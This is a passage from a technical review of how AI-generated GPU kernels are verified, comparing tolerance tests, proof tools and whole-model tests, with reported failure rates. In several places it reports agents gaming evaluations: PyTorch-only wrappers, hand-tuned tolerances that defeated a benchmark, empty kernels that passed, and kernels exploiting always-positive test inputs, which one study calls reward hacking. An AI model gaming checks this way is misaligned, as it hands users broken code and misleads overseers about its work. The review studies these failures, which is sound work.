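| KernelBench | 0.0001 in FP32 | 4.1% | 17 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% | 21 |

Evaluators with an FP32 tolerance of 0.0001 accepted about half as many wrong outputs as those with 0.01. Those with 0.00001 accepted barely fewer wrong outputs than those with 0.0001 and rejected more good kernels. The evaluators also differ in other ways, and a rejection can mean that the evaluator could not run the kernel. Still, the pattern suggests that a tighter tolerance helps up to a point, after which an evaluator needs a different kind of check.

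Harder inputs would have made little difference to these kernels. Of the 62 kernels with wrong outputs that at least one evaluator had accepted, 57 had a relative error above 0.00001 on ordinary inputs. Four more showed other signs, such as a NaN or the wrong data type. Only exp_sqrt needed repeated calls to reveal the fault. But 69 of the 172 good kernels also had relative errors above 0.00001, so a purely relative limit would reject them along with the faulty ones. One of these good kernels, for tanh, was off by 34% on a value so close to zero that the kernel's largest absolute error was below 0.0000002.

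The audit also makes mistakes. It caught 10 of 12 deliberately faulty outputs but missed a kernel that returned an old stored answer and another that worked only at certain shapes. Li and colleagues also had two people review 120 of the kernels without seeing the audit's verdicts. By their estimate, the audit fails 96% of the kernels that reviewers consider faulty but passes only 63% of those they consider clean. The audit and the reviewers disagree partly because the reviewers allowed kernels to use a library if that use was openly disclosed.

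This strictness leaves many tasks without an accepted kernel. Li and colleagues simulated a system that chose from five candidates for each of 232 tasks and delivered one only if it passed the audit. The system delivered a kernel for 62 tasks, while the existing evaluators accepted one for between 93 and 210. Human reviewers objected to one of the 62 kernels and had not reviewed one other. They objected to between 15% and 41% of the kernels that the existing evaluators accepted, often because of undeclared library use.

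## The view that only a proof is enough

Every check described so far runs a kernel on a limited number of inputs, so the kernel may still fail on one that nobody tried. A proof can cover all inputs. Martínez and Sorensen argued in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that AI-written kernels should come with computer-checked proofs, and they called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for the task. They presented this argument in June 2026 at a workshop of the programming-languages conference PLDI.

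### Wrong verdicts from KernelBench

Their main example of false acceptance is KernelBench's softmax task, where correct outputs are around 0.0000025, far below the FP32 tolerance of 0.0001. The benchmark accepted a kernel that skipped half of its outputs, another that stored every value one position too far to the right, and one with a race caused by a missing barrier (an instruction that makes threads wait for one another). Measuring relative error over the whole output would expose the first two faults, so they are evidence against this tolerance more than against testing. The race is harder to catch because its effect depends on timing.

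Martínez and Sorensen give an example of false rejection in which a textbook matrix multiplication adds about a million products in order for each output. Its largest difference from PyTorch's result was 53.5. If the inputs lay between 0 and 1, as KernelBench's often do, a typical output would be about 262,000 and the tolerance about 26, so the difference was about twice the tolerance. When they switched to Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits lost in each addition, the difference fell to about 0.03, so nearly all of the error came from the simple kernel rather than PyTorch. The simple kernel is still correct by Shi's definition if the specification allows an FP32 accumulator and any order of addition. The random-rounding limit for such a sum is about 110, so a calculated tolerance would have accepted the kernel without a proof.

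Five AI-written Triton matrix multiplications also failed, because Triton by default rounds FP32 inputs to TF32 on recent NVIDIA GPUs. All five passed with this rounding switched off. Martínez and Sorensen consider the lower precision "equally defensible", whereas Lin and colleagues flag unrequested reductions in precision as violations.

They also argue that even a better benchmark could miss errors, because a kernel can be right on every input except one, and there are too many combinations of size, layout and block size to test them all. Writing proofs by hand for every kernel would be slow, but they say agents can now write the proofs along with the code.

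### What the proof establishes

The agents used Kuiper, a language for GPU programs introduced in *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026). An agent writes the kernel, the steps of the proof, and a specification of what the kernel should compute. The verifier checks the proof, and Kuiper then translates the kernel into CUDA.

Suppose a kernel adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, using two threads. Thread 0 stores a + b in slot 0 and thread 1 stores c + d in slot 1. Both wait at a barrier, and then thread 0 adds the two slots. A proof has to establish three things:

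1. **Memory:** every position that a thread reads or writes lies inside the array.
2. **Races:** no thread touches a slot while another is writing to it. Thread 0 gains permission to read slot 1 only at the barrier, so if the agent leaves the barrier out, the proof fails.
3. **Formula:** the result corresponds to a + b + c + d.

For the third part, Kuiper uses a relation, written ≈, between a floating-point number and the real number it stands for. If x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then x + y ≈ r + s, where x + y is the rounded sum. The order of addition doesn't change the sum of real numbers, so a kernel that adds the four numbers in another order satisfies the same specification, and the proof needs no tolerance.

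But the relation doesn't limit the error. Suppose the four numbers are 256, 1, −256 and 0, and the kernel adds them in BF16. Thread 0 rounds 257 to 256, thread 1 gets −256, and the kernel returns 0 instead of 1, yet the proof still succeeds.

Martínez and Sorensen used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with a person guiding and reviewing the work, to produce verified kernels for all 100 of KernelBench's single-operation tasks. For some simple operations, such as ReLU, the specification fixes the exact floating-point result. The number of these is given as 14 in the paper's text but 22 in its table. The specifications for the rest, including every matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax, use ≈.

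An early version of the matrix-vector kernel added its million products in simple order and failed KernelBench's tolerance test. The agents fixed the accuracy by switching to Kahan summation, but left the specification unchanged. Both versions satisfied it, so the proof could not have detected the accuracy problem.

A proof also depends on the specification, since an agent can prove a weak statement about an incorrect kernel. Martínez and Sorensen had a person review each specification and searched the code for commands that let an agent skip a proof step. Early on, agents had submitted wrappers that only called PyTorch, and test programs with "hand-tuned tolerances" that defeated the benchmark. A few technical lemmas in Kuiper itself still lack proofs.

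### RESOLVE: test, reduce, prove

Kuiper cannot express everything that fast kernels do, such as some of the newest ways of copying data in the background. In October 2026 Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, a team that includes Martínez and Sorensen, described a way round this:

1. **Test for determinism.** RESOLVE runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input, delaying some memory operations to provoke races. Every run must leave exactly the same bits in memory.
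2. **Reduce.** If the kernel's output differs from the reference's, an agent rewrites both programs with as little parallelism as possible. Each simpler version must match its original bit for bit on every test input.
3. **Prove.** Agents translate the simpler versions into Kuiper and check again that the bits match. They write a specification from the reference alone, then prove that both programs satisfy it.

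The team had GPT-5.6 Sol write an optimised kernel for each of the same 100 tasks, retrying until it passed KernelBench's tolerance test. They report outcomes for 31 of these kernels:

| Outcome | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Deterministic and identical to the reference, bit for bit | 15 |
| Empty kernel that computed nothing | 2 |
| Proved to compute the same formula | 11 |
| Inconclusive because Kuiper lacked an instruction | 2 |
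| Inconclusive because the kernel used an approximation | 1 |

The two empty kernels were supposed to compute ELU and hard tanh. The test inputs are a more likely reason they were accepted than the tolerance test, which Vedadi Gargary and colleagues blame. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged, and hard tanh leaves everything between −1 and 1 unchanged. If the inputs lay between 0 and 1, a program that returned its input would have been correct every time. A few negative inputs would have exposed the ELU kernel, and a few inputs above 1 would have exposed the hard tanh kernel. RESOLVE found both kernels by counting memory accesses, before any proof began.

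In the approximate kernel, which computes a sigmoid, the agent replaced the exponential with a short polynomial. The two formulas differ over the real numbers, so they can't be proved equal, even if the polynomial is accurate enough for any practical use. Deciding whether it is accurate enough requires a limit on the error, which the team leaves to future work.

The 14 kernels that went through all three steps took a median of 143 minutes, with a range of 58 to 344. The determinism test alone took a median of about a minute and a half. Median token use per kernel was 5.72 million input tokens and 73,400 output tokens, nearly all for the specification and proof. This kind of proof is therefore better suited to a finished kernel than to every version an agent tries.

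The team tested how well that first step works by having an agent plant synchronisation faults, which gave 143 faulty kernels that ran. The test flagged 92, and 90 of those varied between runs even without added delays. Of the 51 it missed, 31 never changed the final output. The other 20 had conflicts inside a single warp, where the tool cannot separate the threads. The test also found four causes of varying output in three very large kernels from existing projects. Two of these causes were clear bugs, both in a kernel that runs all 24 layers of a language model in one launch.

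RESOLVE's guarantee still depends partly on tests, because only matching test outputs connect the original kernel to the agent's simpler rewrite. If the original mishandles an input that no test covers and the rewrite handles it correctly, the proof will succeed even though the original is faulty.

### RACER: comparing formulas

Vu and Tan check the compiled kernel itself. Their tool, RACER, runs a kernel with symbols in place of numbers, so each output becomes a formula. It does the same with the reference and subtracts one formula from the other. If one program computes (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², the difference simplifies to zero, so the two programs agree for every x and y.

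A past bug in vLLM shows how the tool finds a fault. The kernel rotates pairs of numbers to encode a word's position, but it paired the wrong elements. For one output, the two formulas were:

- reference: c₀x₀ − s₀x₁
- kernel: c₀x₀ − s₀x₂

The difference is s₀(x₁ − x₂). It equals 1 when s₀ and x₁ are 1 and x₂ is 0, which gives the developer a concrete input on which the kernel fails.

Vu and Tan ran RACER on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. RACER proved 1,698 of them equivalent to a reference or to another configuration of the same kernel, with no sign of a fault. Each proof holds only for the shapes and launch settings checked. Another 499 used features RACER does not support. For 40 kernels that RACER proved equivalent, a check took six seconds on average, far less time than RESOLVE's proofs took.

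The study reports 82 bugs, of which 76 were new. Developers or other contributors have confirmed 41 of the new ones. One kernel should have returned zero for inputs up to and including 0.5, but it returned 0.5 for an input of exactly 0.5, a value that random tests seldom produce. Another wrote 4,096 results into an array with room for 64. The first 64 were right, so a test that compared only those would pass.

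Vu and Tan estimate that an ordinary tolerance test could find at most 47 of the 82 bugs, even if it tried every possible input. Most of the other 35 involve leftover memory, accesses outside an array or races. Other kinds of test can find some of these, and NVIDIA's sanitizer detected 18 of the 82. The study covers production libraries, so it does not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

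### Faults that disappear over the real numbers

RACER also calculates with exact real numbers. This lets it find a wrong formula whose effect is smaller than any workable tolerance, but it leaves rounding out of the comparison. The same is true of LARK, which Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) described in November. In LARK, agents write proofs about CUDA and HIP kernels in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper states that the proofs do not cover rounding, overflow or quantisation.

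Applied to faults described earlier, a proof over the real numbers should give these verdicts, if the tool supports the formats involved:

| Fault | Formula over the real numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Using the next block's scale | Different | Reject |
| Padding a softmax row with 0 instead of −∞ | Different | Reject |
| Adding 4,096 numbers in a BF16 accumulator | Same | Accept |
| Dividing by the scale after converting to FP8 | Same | Accept |
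| Rounding a scale to BF16 | Same | Accept |

Such a proof can therefore rule out some mistakes in low-precision kernels, but not those caused by rounding or overflow. If AMD's moe_gemm kernel failed in FP8 because of rounding differences, as Younesian and colleagues report, a proof over the real numbers would not have revealed the problem.

LARK's own experiments do not test this weakness. LARK rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a fault, but these were faults such as a wrong operator, address or loop limit. None simply lowered the precision. LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from production libraries. It rejected the tenth because of a race, although the output is still correct because the kernel discards the affected value.

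Proofs can help with autotuning, depending on what they cover. Kuiper can verify a kernel for a family of block sizes at once, which would rule out a tuning setting with a missing mask. Trials that add to the same buffer are harder to cover, because the fault lies in the repeated launches and not in the kernel. RACER treats uninitialised memory as unknown, which is how it found a kernel that added its result to an uncleared buffer. But if whoever sets up the check declares that the buffer starts at zero, the same kernel passes, and the autotuner can still corrupt its output.

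### Tools that deal with rounding

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) prove statements about FP32 numbers instead of real numbers. An agent writes a CUDA kernel, and fixed programs translate both the kernel and the PyTorch code into Lean. The agent must then prove that the kernel and the PyTorch code return the same FP32 value for every input. A second tool, VerCors, checks that the kernel is memory-safe and free of races. On 30 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5 completed both proofs for 22 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 11.

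This method caught a kernel that had replaced the exponential function expf with the faster, less accurate __expf. Kuiper would accept that change because Vedadi Gargary and colleagues gave the two functions the same specification. The FP32 proof also rejected a softmax that dropped NaNs and a ReLU that returned −0 instead of 0, a difference that would affect few programs.

The drawback is that the kernel must round exactly as the specification does. The order of addition is part of that specification, so a matrix multiplication that splits its sums for speed would normally fail. Browne and colleagues were not trying to produce fast kernels. For the exponential, their method checks only whether both programs apply the same function to the same number, and does not model the function itself.

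What these systems do about rounding differs considerably:

| System | Numbers in the proof | Treatment of rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper | Mostly real | No error limits; left to future research |
| RESOLVE | Real | Left to future work |
| RACER | Real | Excluded from the comparison |
| LARK | Real | Left to a separate GPU test with a stated tolerance |
| Browne and colleagues | FP32 | Results must be identical |

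None of them proves that a kernel's error stays below a useful limit, but tools for other kinds of programs do. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) surveys several. FPTaylor calculates error limits for programs that mix number formats, and version 0.9.3 produces proofs that another program can check. LAProof contains proved error limits for matrix products, and its developers connected one of its sparse-matrix results to C code. To do the same for a GPU kernel, someone would also have to model the threads and how tensor cores round.

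Even a worst-case limit on rounding error would distinguish some kernels that are equivalent in real-number arithmetic. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the limit is small with an FP32 accumulator but guarantees nothing with a BF16 one, so an agent that had to prove a limit could not accumulate in BF16 without changing how the kernel adds the terms.

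## The view that the whole model's output should decide

Someone has to choose the limit on a kernel's error, whether a tolerance test or a proof enforces it. Some researchers argue that the choice should depend on how the error affects the model that uses the kernel. An error of 0.01 may be harmless in one part of a model and ruin the answers in another, and testing the kernel alone cannot show which will happen. They therefore put the kernel into a real model, run the model on real data and compare its outputs with those it gave without the kernel.

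Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*. An optimised kernel approximated GELU closely enough to pass the usual BF16 test. When it replaced every GELU in ViT-Base, an image-recognition model, its small errors carried through the later layers, and the model's label for one picture changed from sea lion to weasel.

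### Accepted kernels in 13 models

Wang and colleagues took 1,160 optimised kernels from KernelBench's public leaderboard and from CUDA-L1, a system that trains a language model to speed up CUDA code. All had passed a test with KernelBench's current tolerances. In each evaluation, they replaced one type of operation everywhere it occurred in one of 13 models, then ran the model on a fixed set of 256 to 3,612 inputs. The models answer questions, solve maths problems, classify images and text, and transcribe speech.

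| Effect of the replacement | Share of 2,739 evaluations |
|---|---|
| At least one output changed | 55.28% |
| At least one correct output became wrong | 41.66% |
| More than 10% of outputs changed | 9.1% |
| Accuracy moved by at most 0.5 points | 94.7% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 1 point | 2.3% |
| Accuracy fell by more than 50 points | 0.4% (11 evaluations) |

In the worst case, Google's Gemma-4-E4B language model fell from 67.0% to 5.5% accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Random guessing would score about 25%.

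In the median evaluation, only 0.07% of outputs changed. In evaluations where at most 1% of outputs changed, 95.5% of the changes came from inputs where the model's two best answers were less than five percentage points apart in probability, although such inputs made up only 11.3% of the total. In evaluations where more than 10% of outputs changed, the model changed its answer on 62% of the inputs where its first choice had led by at least 50 percentage points. An evaluator could use this difference to separate probable faults from ordinary rounding.

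The 11 severe losses come from only a few kernels. Six involve ConvNeXT, an image-recognition model, where the same two kernels each failed in FP32, FP16 and BF16. The other five involve Gemma-4-E4B on MMLU.

### Why kernels that pass the same test differ so much

Wang and colleagues tried three kernels for ConvNeXT's linear layers, which are matrix multiplications. Two lowered the model's accuracy on one set of images by about 52 points, and the third did not lower it. All three compute the same products and write each result to the same place. The main visible difference is which of the GPU's two axes handles the rows and which handles the columns. That determines what work each thread does and the pattern in which the threads read memory.

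Rounding is an unlikely cause, because the loss was almost the same in FP32 as in the two 16-bit formats. When the researchers compared one of these kernels call by call with the reference, the first difference they found was at most 0.0000081. They did not establish the cause. A launch or memory fault that appears only at the sizes the model uses would fit the results better than a loose tolerance.

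The Gemma losses are concentrated in lm_head, the final matrix multiplication, which scores every possible next token (a word or part of one). In FP16, two of the three lm_head kernels each lowered Gemma-4-E4B's MMLU accuracy by 59.5 points. With each of them, at least one answer option had an infinite or NaN score on 840 of the 1,000 questions. The third kernel produced no invalid predictions and left accuracy unchanged. The study does not trace this difference to the code either, but a simple check for infinities and NaNs on the model's own inputs would have exposed both faulty kernels. These cases therefore support better kernel tests as well as model-level tests.

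### The same error in different places

To separate the size of an error from its location, Wang and colleagues kept the original kernels and added a random error to every number that one operation produced. Each error was between a tenth of a chosen limit and the full limit, with a random sign. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in FP16, with a limit of 0.01:

| Operation | Questions that went from right to wrong | Change in accuracy, in points |
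|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after attention | 53.0% | −47.0 |
| Softmax in attention | 12.8% | −7.9 |
| Linear layers | 1.9% | −1.2 |
| lm_head | 0% | 0 |

Errors in the normalisation step changed 73.6% of the answers, while errors in lm_head changed none. The normalisation step runs in every layer, so its errors recur and pass through all later operations. In a long softmax row, an error of 0.01 can be larger than the value itself. lm_head runs last, and an error of 0.01 there can change the answer only if the two best scores are within about 0.02 of each other.

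A single tolerance for all operations will therefore be too strict for some or too loose for others. Across the models, the share of changed outputs typically differed by 18.4 percentage points between the most and least sensitive operations at this error size. Switching to another dataset for the same task typically made a difference of only 0.83 points.

The experiment also helps to explain the lm_head failures. Real replacement kernels for lm_head in Gemma-4-12B lowered results by more than 1 point in nine of 18 evaluations, although random errors of up to 0.01 there did no harm on MMLU. This suggests that the kernels made much larger errors inside the model than in the tolerance test. The comparison is imperfect, because the test also allows an error of 1% of each score, and a real kernel's errors may all be in the same direction.

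### Kernels that fail together

A kernel can also work in a model until other new kernels are added. *FastKernels* measured this with five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 132 operations from 11 models. The operations range from single steps to whole layers, which call the smaller operations inside them. The evaluator first tested each kernel with production code for everything else. A kernel passed if it was correct and at least as fast as the production version. The evaluator then switched on all of an agent's passing kernels at once, so that each layer used the agent's own smaller kernels.

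Of the 71 winning layers, 26 (37%) then failed the correctness test. Half of these failures came from Codex, which failed on 13 of its 18 layers. Accumulated error is one possible reason. If the test allows an error of 0.01, a layer that is off by 0.006 passes but may fail once a smaller kernel inside it adds another 0.006. *FastKernels* does not report how many of the 26 failed this way, so some may have been accurate enough for practical use and others badly wrong.

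The agents could avoid most of these failures by building on their own finished work. When they rewrote the larger operations with their smaller kernels already in place, 80 layers were both correct and fast enough to win, compared with 45 when the evaluator combined separately written kernels.

The evaluator also put each agent's two sets of winners, one written separately and one written in sequence, into all 11 models. Only 22 of these 110 deployments ran correctly without changes. Another 72 crashed, one ran but fell short of the required correctness score, and 15 ran but gave badly wrong outputs, with errors that the individual kernel tests had missed. Some of these 15 made the image generator FLUX produce only texture, and others filled the output of Oasis, a model that simulates interactive worlds, with NaNs.

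Testing kernels in isolation also gave a misleading comparison of the agents. When tested alone, Claude Code's separately written kernels matched or beat KDA's. But after the evaluator removed kernels that broke a model, KDA's set worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six.

### How much change is acceptable

A changed output does not prove that a kernel is faulty. SGLang, a program for serving language models, can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling turned off. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, this happens mainly because the number of requests processed together changes the order in which numbers are added. Chen reports that replacing one 8-bit matrix-multiplication kernel with another, both presumed correct, changed all eight texts that a model generated. The 55.28% in Wang and colleagues' study is therefore not an error rate. They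 did not run a second correct kernel for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the changes were unavoidable.

Accuracy scores can also vary with the serving program. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models in different serving programs on the same type of GPU. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama. Such gaps can come from different default settings as well as different kernels, so they do not measure rounding noise alone. Qwen3 4B's GSM8K scores differed by at most 0.4 points between programs.

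Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect because test scores vary. SGLang's *Contribution Guide* asks developers to test accuracy if their code changes a model's output, but it calls its GSM8K script mainly a sanity check and warns that scores can vary by 1–5%. Suppose a kernel turns ten right answers wrong and five wrong answers right in a test of 1,000 questions. Accuracy falls by 0.5 points, but if each of the 15 changed answers were equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a loss at least that large would occur 15% of the time.

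*FastKernels* deals with this by measuring the noise. It runs the production version again in a fresh process, which repeats the compilation and autotuning choices, and records how much the outputs differ from those of the first run. The 95th percentile of these differences becomes a threshold, g. A new kernel set whose difference d is no greater than g gets full marks. Above g, its score is

(0.5 − d) / (0.5 − g)

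until d reaches 0.5, where the score becomes zero. The set passes if its average score is at least 0.9. For language models, d is the share of tokens for which the new version would have made a different first choice, given the same preceding text.

For Llama-3.1-8B, g is 0.018. A set that changed 4% of the token choices in every request would score about 0.95 and pass, and a set could change up to about 6.6% and still pass. The designers picked the 0.5 and the 0.9 by hand, so this method still depends on a chosen tolerance, now applied to the model's output. KDA's two sets stayed in first and second place when the designers halved or doubled g and the 0.5 limit.

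Chen removes the noise for models with 8-bit integer weights and activations by restricting every scale to a power of two. Multiplying by such a scale normally changes only a number's exponent, so correct kernels can multiply by the scales in any order and get the same bits. A difference between two kernels' outputs in such a model therefore points to a fault. With this restriction, two different kernels produced identical texts for all eight prompts at each of three model sizes. The restriction changed perplexity by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

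### What a model-level test costs and what it can miss

Running a whole model takes far longer than checking one kernel. According to LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026), validation is expensive because many changes need tests with real models on several types of GPU. In *FastKernels*, the largest model used four GPUs, and the evaluator checked its correctness on only 32 samples. An agent that tries dozens of kernels an hour could not run such a test on each one.

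A model's failure also does not show which kernel caused it. When an error message did not name the kernel, *FastKernels* searched for it by removing kernels and rerunning the model. In 24 of the 110 deployments, it ran out of allowed attempts without finding a set of kernels that worked.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the results of their random-error experiment to decide which kernels to test first. They trained a predictor on those results, and it flagged 61–91% of the real replacements that lowered the score by more than 0.5 points, depending on how strict they made the predictor. They tested it only on the models and operations it had learned from, so it may do worse on new ones.

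The choice of test data can hide a serious fault. The two FP16 kernels that lowered Gemma-4-E4B's MMLU score by 59.5 points had little effect on GSM8K, where no FP16 replacement in that model lowered the score by more than 0.9 points. A developer who ran only GSM8K would probably have accepted both. The two tests may use lm_head on matrices of different sizes, since MMLU needs only one set of scores per question and GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer.

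The choice of model matters in the same way. None of the 792 replacements in ViT-Base and ViT-Large lowered the model's score by more than 0.5 points. The replacements included three linear-layer kernels in each format. If these were the same three that Wang and colleagues tried in ConvNeXT, testing only the ViT models would have missed the two faulty ones.

Capable models can also compensate for errors. In 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Anthropic's Claude models. One was a compiler fault in an operation that selects the most likely next tokens on Google's TPU chips. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, InfoQ (2025) reports. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2025), its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model-level test could miss a faulty agent-written GPU kernel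 in the same way, though no such kernel was involved here.

Some developers use models to choose inputs for kernel tests. *FastKernels* recorded 12.4 million calls while running its 11 models and reduced them to 582 test cases. LMSYS describes a similar approach to a new attention kernel for the language model Kimi Linear. With the new kernel, the model's GSM8K score moved from 91.5% to 92.0%, which gave no sign of a problem. The developers still tested the kernel separately on values of the size the model produces, because the kernel also had to avoid numerical overflow.

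## How common the errors are, and which side is right when two checks disagree

No study has specifically counted the kernels that silently return wrong numbers after an agent tested them and believed them correct. Published failure rates range from 0.4% to 39.5%, mostly because researchers started from different kernels and defined failure differently.

### What each rate counts

| Study | Failures | Rate | What counts as a failure |
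|---|---|---|---|
| Younesian and colleagues | About 5 of 576 | 0.9% | A finished HIP-to-HIP kernel fails AMD's correctness test |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 of 87 | 16% | A finished kernel fails a later re-test |
| Li and colleagues | 136 of 548 | 24.8% | An accepted kernel fails further FP32 tests |
| Shah and Shrestha | 1,043 of 2,638 | 39.5% | An accepted kernel fails in a way that involves no tolerance |
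| The same, without the NaN check | 229 of 2,638 | 8.7% | As above |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 of 2,739 | 0.4% | An accepted kernel costs a model more than 50 points of accuracy |

Younesian et al. and Chen et al. re-tested kernels that agents had just finished. The other three teams re-tested published kernels that had already passed a benchmark's test, and did not examine the sessions that produced them. These three teams' error rates therefore measure what a benchmark's test misses, which may differ from what an agent's own check misses. Established libraries have faulty kernels too. Vu and Tan found 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels, or about 3.4 per hundred.

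The definition of failure probably has the largest effect on the failure rate. In Wang and colleagues' data, 0.4% of replacements lowered a model's accuracy by more than 50 points, 4.4% lowered it by more than half a point, and 55% changed at least one output. Li and colleagues' failure rate rises from 25% to 91% if kernels that fail only on 16-bit inputs also count. Shah and Shrestha report rates from 8.7% to 62.1%, depending on which checks are included.

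The studies also handled visible failures differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Wang and colleagues excluded any kernel that crashed inside the model or fell back on the original code, while the 16% from Chen and colleagues includes crashes and failed builds.

The kernels also come from very different sources. AMD's agents started from a working HIP kernel and could run the evaluator's own script, so one would expect a low rate. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment had to write their own tests. Shah and Shrestha used a collection of 8,920 worked examples for training a model to write Triton, which are quite different from code a company would deploy. They took only matrix multiplications, attention, normalisation and similar operations, nearly all of which add up many numbers, making rounding and masking faults more likely. The collection does not record whether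 a kernel was correct, so they relied on recorded speedups. In one case they examined by hand, the collection listed a speedup for a kernel whose output their program could not read.

### Older models and harder inputs

A weaker model writes more wrong kernels, so more wrong kernels pass the same test. Agarwal and colleagues gave several models the same 56 KernelBench tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, got 17.9% right on its first attempt. Another 68% of its kernels did not compile, and the remaining 14% or so compiled but were wrong. GPT-5.6 got 91.1% right, and the other 9% or so compiled but were wrong.

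If c is the share of correct kernels, w the share that compile but are wrong, and p the chance that the test passes a wrong one, then

share of accepted kernels that are wrong = p·w / (c + p·w)

With p at 2%, about 1.6% of Qwen's accepted kernels would be wrong, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.6's, even though the test is equally good in both cases. Results from old collections are therefore a poor guide to current agents. Of the 838 kernels that Li and colleagues began with, 526 came from KernelBench's published samples and 227 from the AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system from Sakana AI.

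The measured failure rate also depends on the test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes hidden tests with four kinds of input. Negating the usual inputs exposed the most failures for every model and difficulty level, mainly because kernels had exploited the usual inputs all being positive. The paper classes this as reward hacking. Inputs that provoke overflow or underflow exposed fewer failures, which the paper regards as genuine mistakes. A failure rate that combines the two overstates how often agents make genuine mistakes.

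A study can also overcount failures if its tolerance is too strict. *KernelBench-Verified* uses 0.001, because rounding in a parallel sum can plausibly reach 0.0006, and warns that 0.0001 would bias which kernels survive. Li and colleagues used 0.0001 for FP32. They also assumed that a kernel must handle any finite number, without checking whether the kernels' publishers had promised this. Some of their 136 failures may therefore be correct kernels, or kernels that work on every input their authors intended.

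### The 2025 audit of KernelBench

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, published in July 2025, gives the best-known early estimate. The researchers noticed that KernelBench varied the values in its test inputs but never their shape or memory layout. To find out how much this mattered, they gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model, three AI-written kernels for each of the benchmark's single-operation tasks and asked it to look for flaws and write a test for each one. After people checked the tests, the researchers ran them on all the kernels the AI CUDA Engineer had produced.

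One study concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. For example, if the benchmark had reported 80%, the true share would have been 49%.

This figure is much larger than the one AMD found in 2026, but the two are hard to compare. The audit's kernels came from older models, and KernelBench has since repaired many of its tasks. The audit also tested shapes and layouts that the original tasks did not use. A kernel written for rows of 1,024 numbers may fail on rows of 1,000 and still meet its task's requirements. Whether that failure counts as an error depends on what the user expects the kernel to handle.

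The paper's example kernel is also less clear than its headline figure. In this layer normalisation kernel, each thread adds up part of a row and stores its subtotal in shared memory, and the threads then combine the subtotals. According to the paper, the kernel reads uninitialised memory when it has more threads than the row has numbers. But in the printed code, a thread with nothing to add stores a zero, so four threads still add up a row of three numbers correctly.

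The code does go wrong when the number of threads is not a power of two. With six threads, it adds six subtotals in pairs to get three, then adds the second to the first and leaves out the third. This fault is different from the one the paper describes. The audit's 31% figure comes from tests that people had checked, so this example does not overturn it.

### Wrong formulas or lost precision

A failure rate also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes caused the failures. *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) examined this in software for training and running large models. It used 36 changes that developers had made to Megatron-LM, vLLM and the reinforcement learning library verl. Six models had to reimplement each change, with up to two and a half hours and a machine with eight GPUs. The changes averaged 17 files and 1,818 lines, so these tasks are much broader than writing one kernel.

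The developers' own tests checked no numerical results for 24 of the 36 changes, so Deng and colleagues had an agent write hidden tests to fill such gaps. To validate the hidden tests, the agent also wrote patches that passed the developers' tests but broke something the change was meant to do. A hidden test had to reject all of these patches and accept the developers' real change three times in a row. Of 216 submissions, 102 passed the developers' tests, and 33 of those (32%) failed the hidden ones.

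The researchers classified the failures of five of the six models, which had made 180 submissions. Structural errors, such as crashes and mismatched shapes, were the most common and affected 85 submissions. In 24 submissions the code ran and fitted the surrounding program but computed wrong values. All 24 contained a wrong algorithm, and none failed only because of lost precision. One patch returned a loss of 19.95 where the correct value was zero. Others added gradients across GPUs when they should have averaged them.

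Deng and colleagues found this surprising because, in their own work as developers, matching the precision is usually harder than getting the algorithm right. The finding fits the physics programs in Sun and colleagues' study, where most failures were far outside the tolerance. It also suggests that tests with simple tolerances would catch many of agents' mistakes if someone ran them on the right inputs.

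The result may not apply directly to kernels, though. The task descriptions deliberately withheld formulas and numerical constants, so the agents had to work out the mathematics themselves. An agent that speeds up an existing kernel already has the formula and is under pressure to compute it faster, so it has fewer chances to get the formula wrong and more reason to reduce precision.

The researchers called an error "precision-only" only if the same patch passed a separate check of its logic. If wrong numbers appeared only with a particular option or mode, they classified the error as condition-specific behaviour, a category with 35 submissions. A kernel that failed only with an FP8 option switched on could have been counted there.

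Even without these problems, 24 cases could not rule out precision errors. If 12% of numerical failures came from precision alone, a sample of 24 would contain no such failures about 5% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger because different models often made the same mistake on the same task.

### Evaluators make mistakes too

When an agent's check passes a kernel and an independent check fails it, the independent check has the advantage that the agent cannot influence it. But evaluators are also programs written by people or agents, so they can be wrong too. Agarwal and colleagues recorded the errors in their own measurements and found ten in 19 experiments. Each had led them to a confident but wrong conclusion before they noticed it.

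Two of these errors made correct convolution kernels look wrong. In one, the evaluator computed relative error by dividing by the reference value, or by 10⁻¹² if the reference was smaller than that. Where the reference is zero, a harmless difference of 0.001 becomes a relative error of a billion. This made three correct convolutions appear wrong by a factor of 10¹¹.

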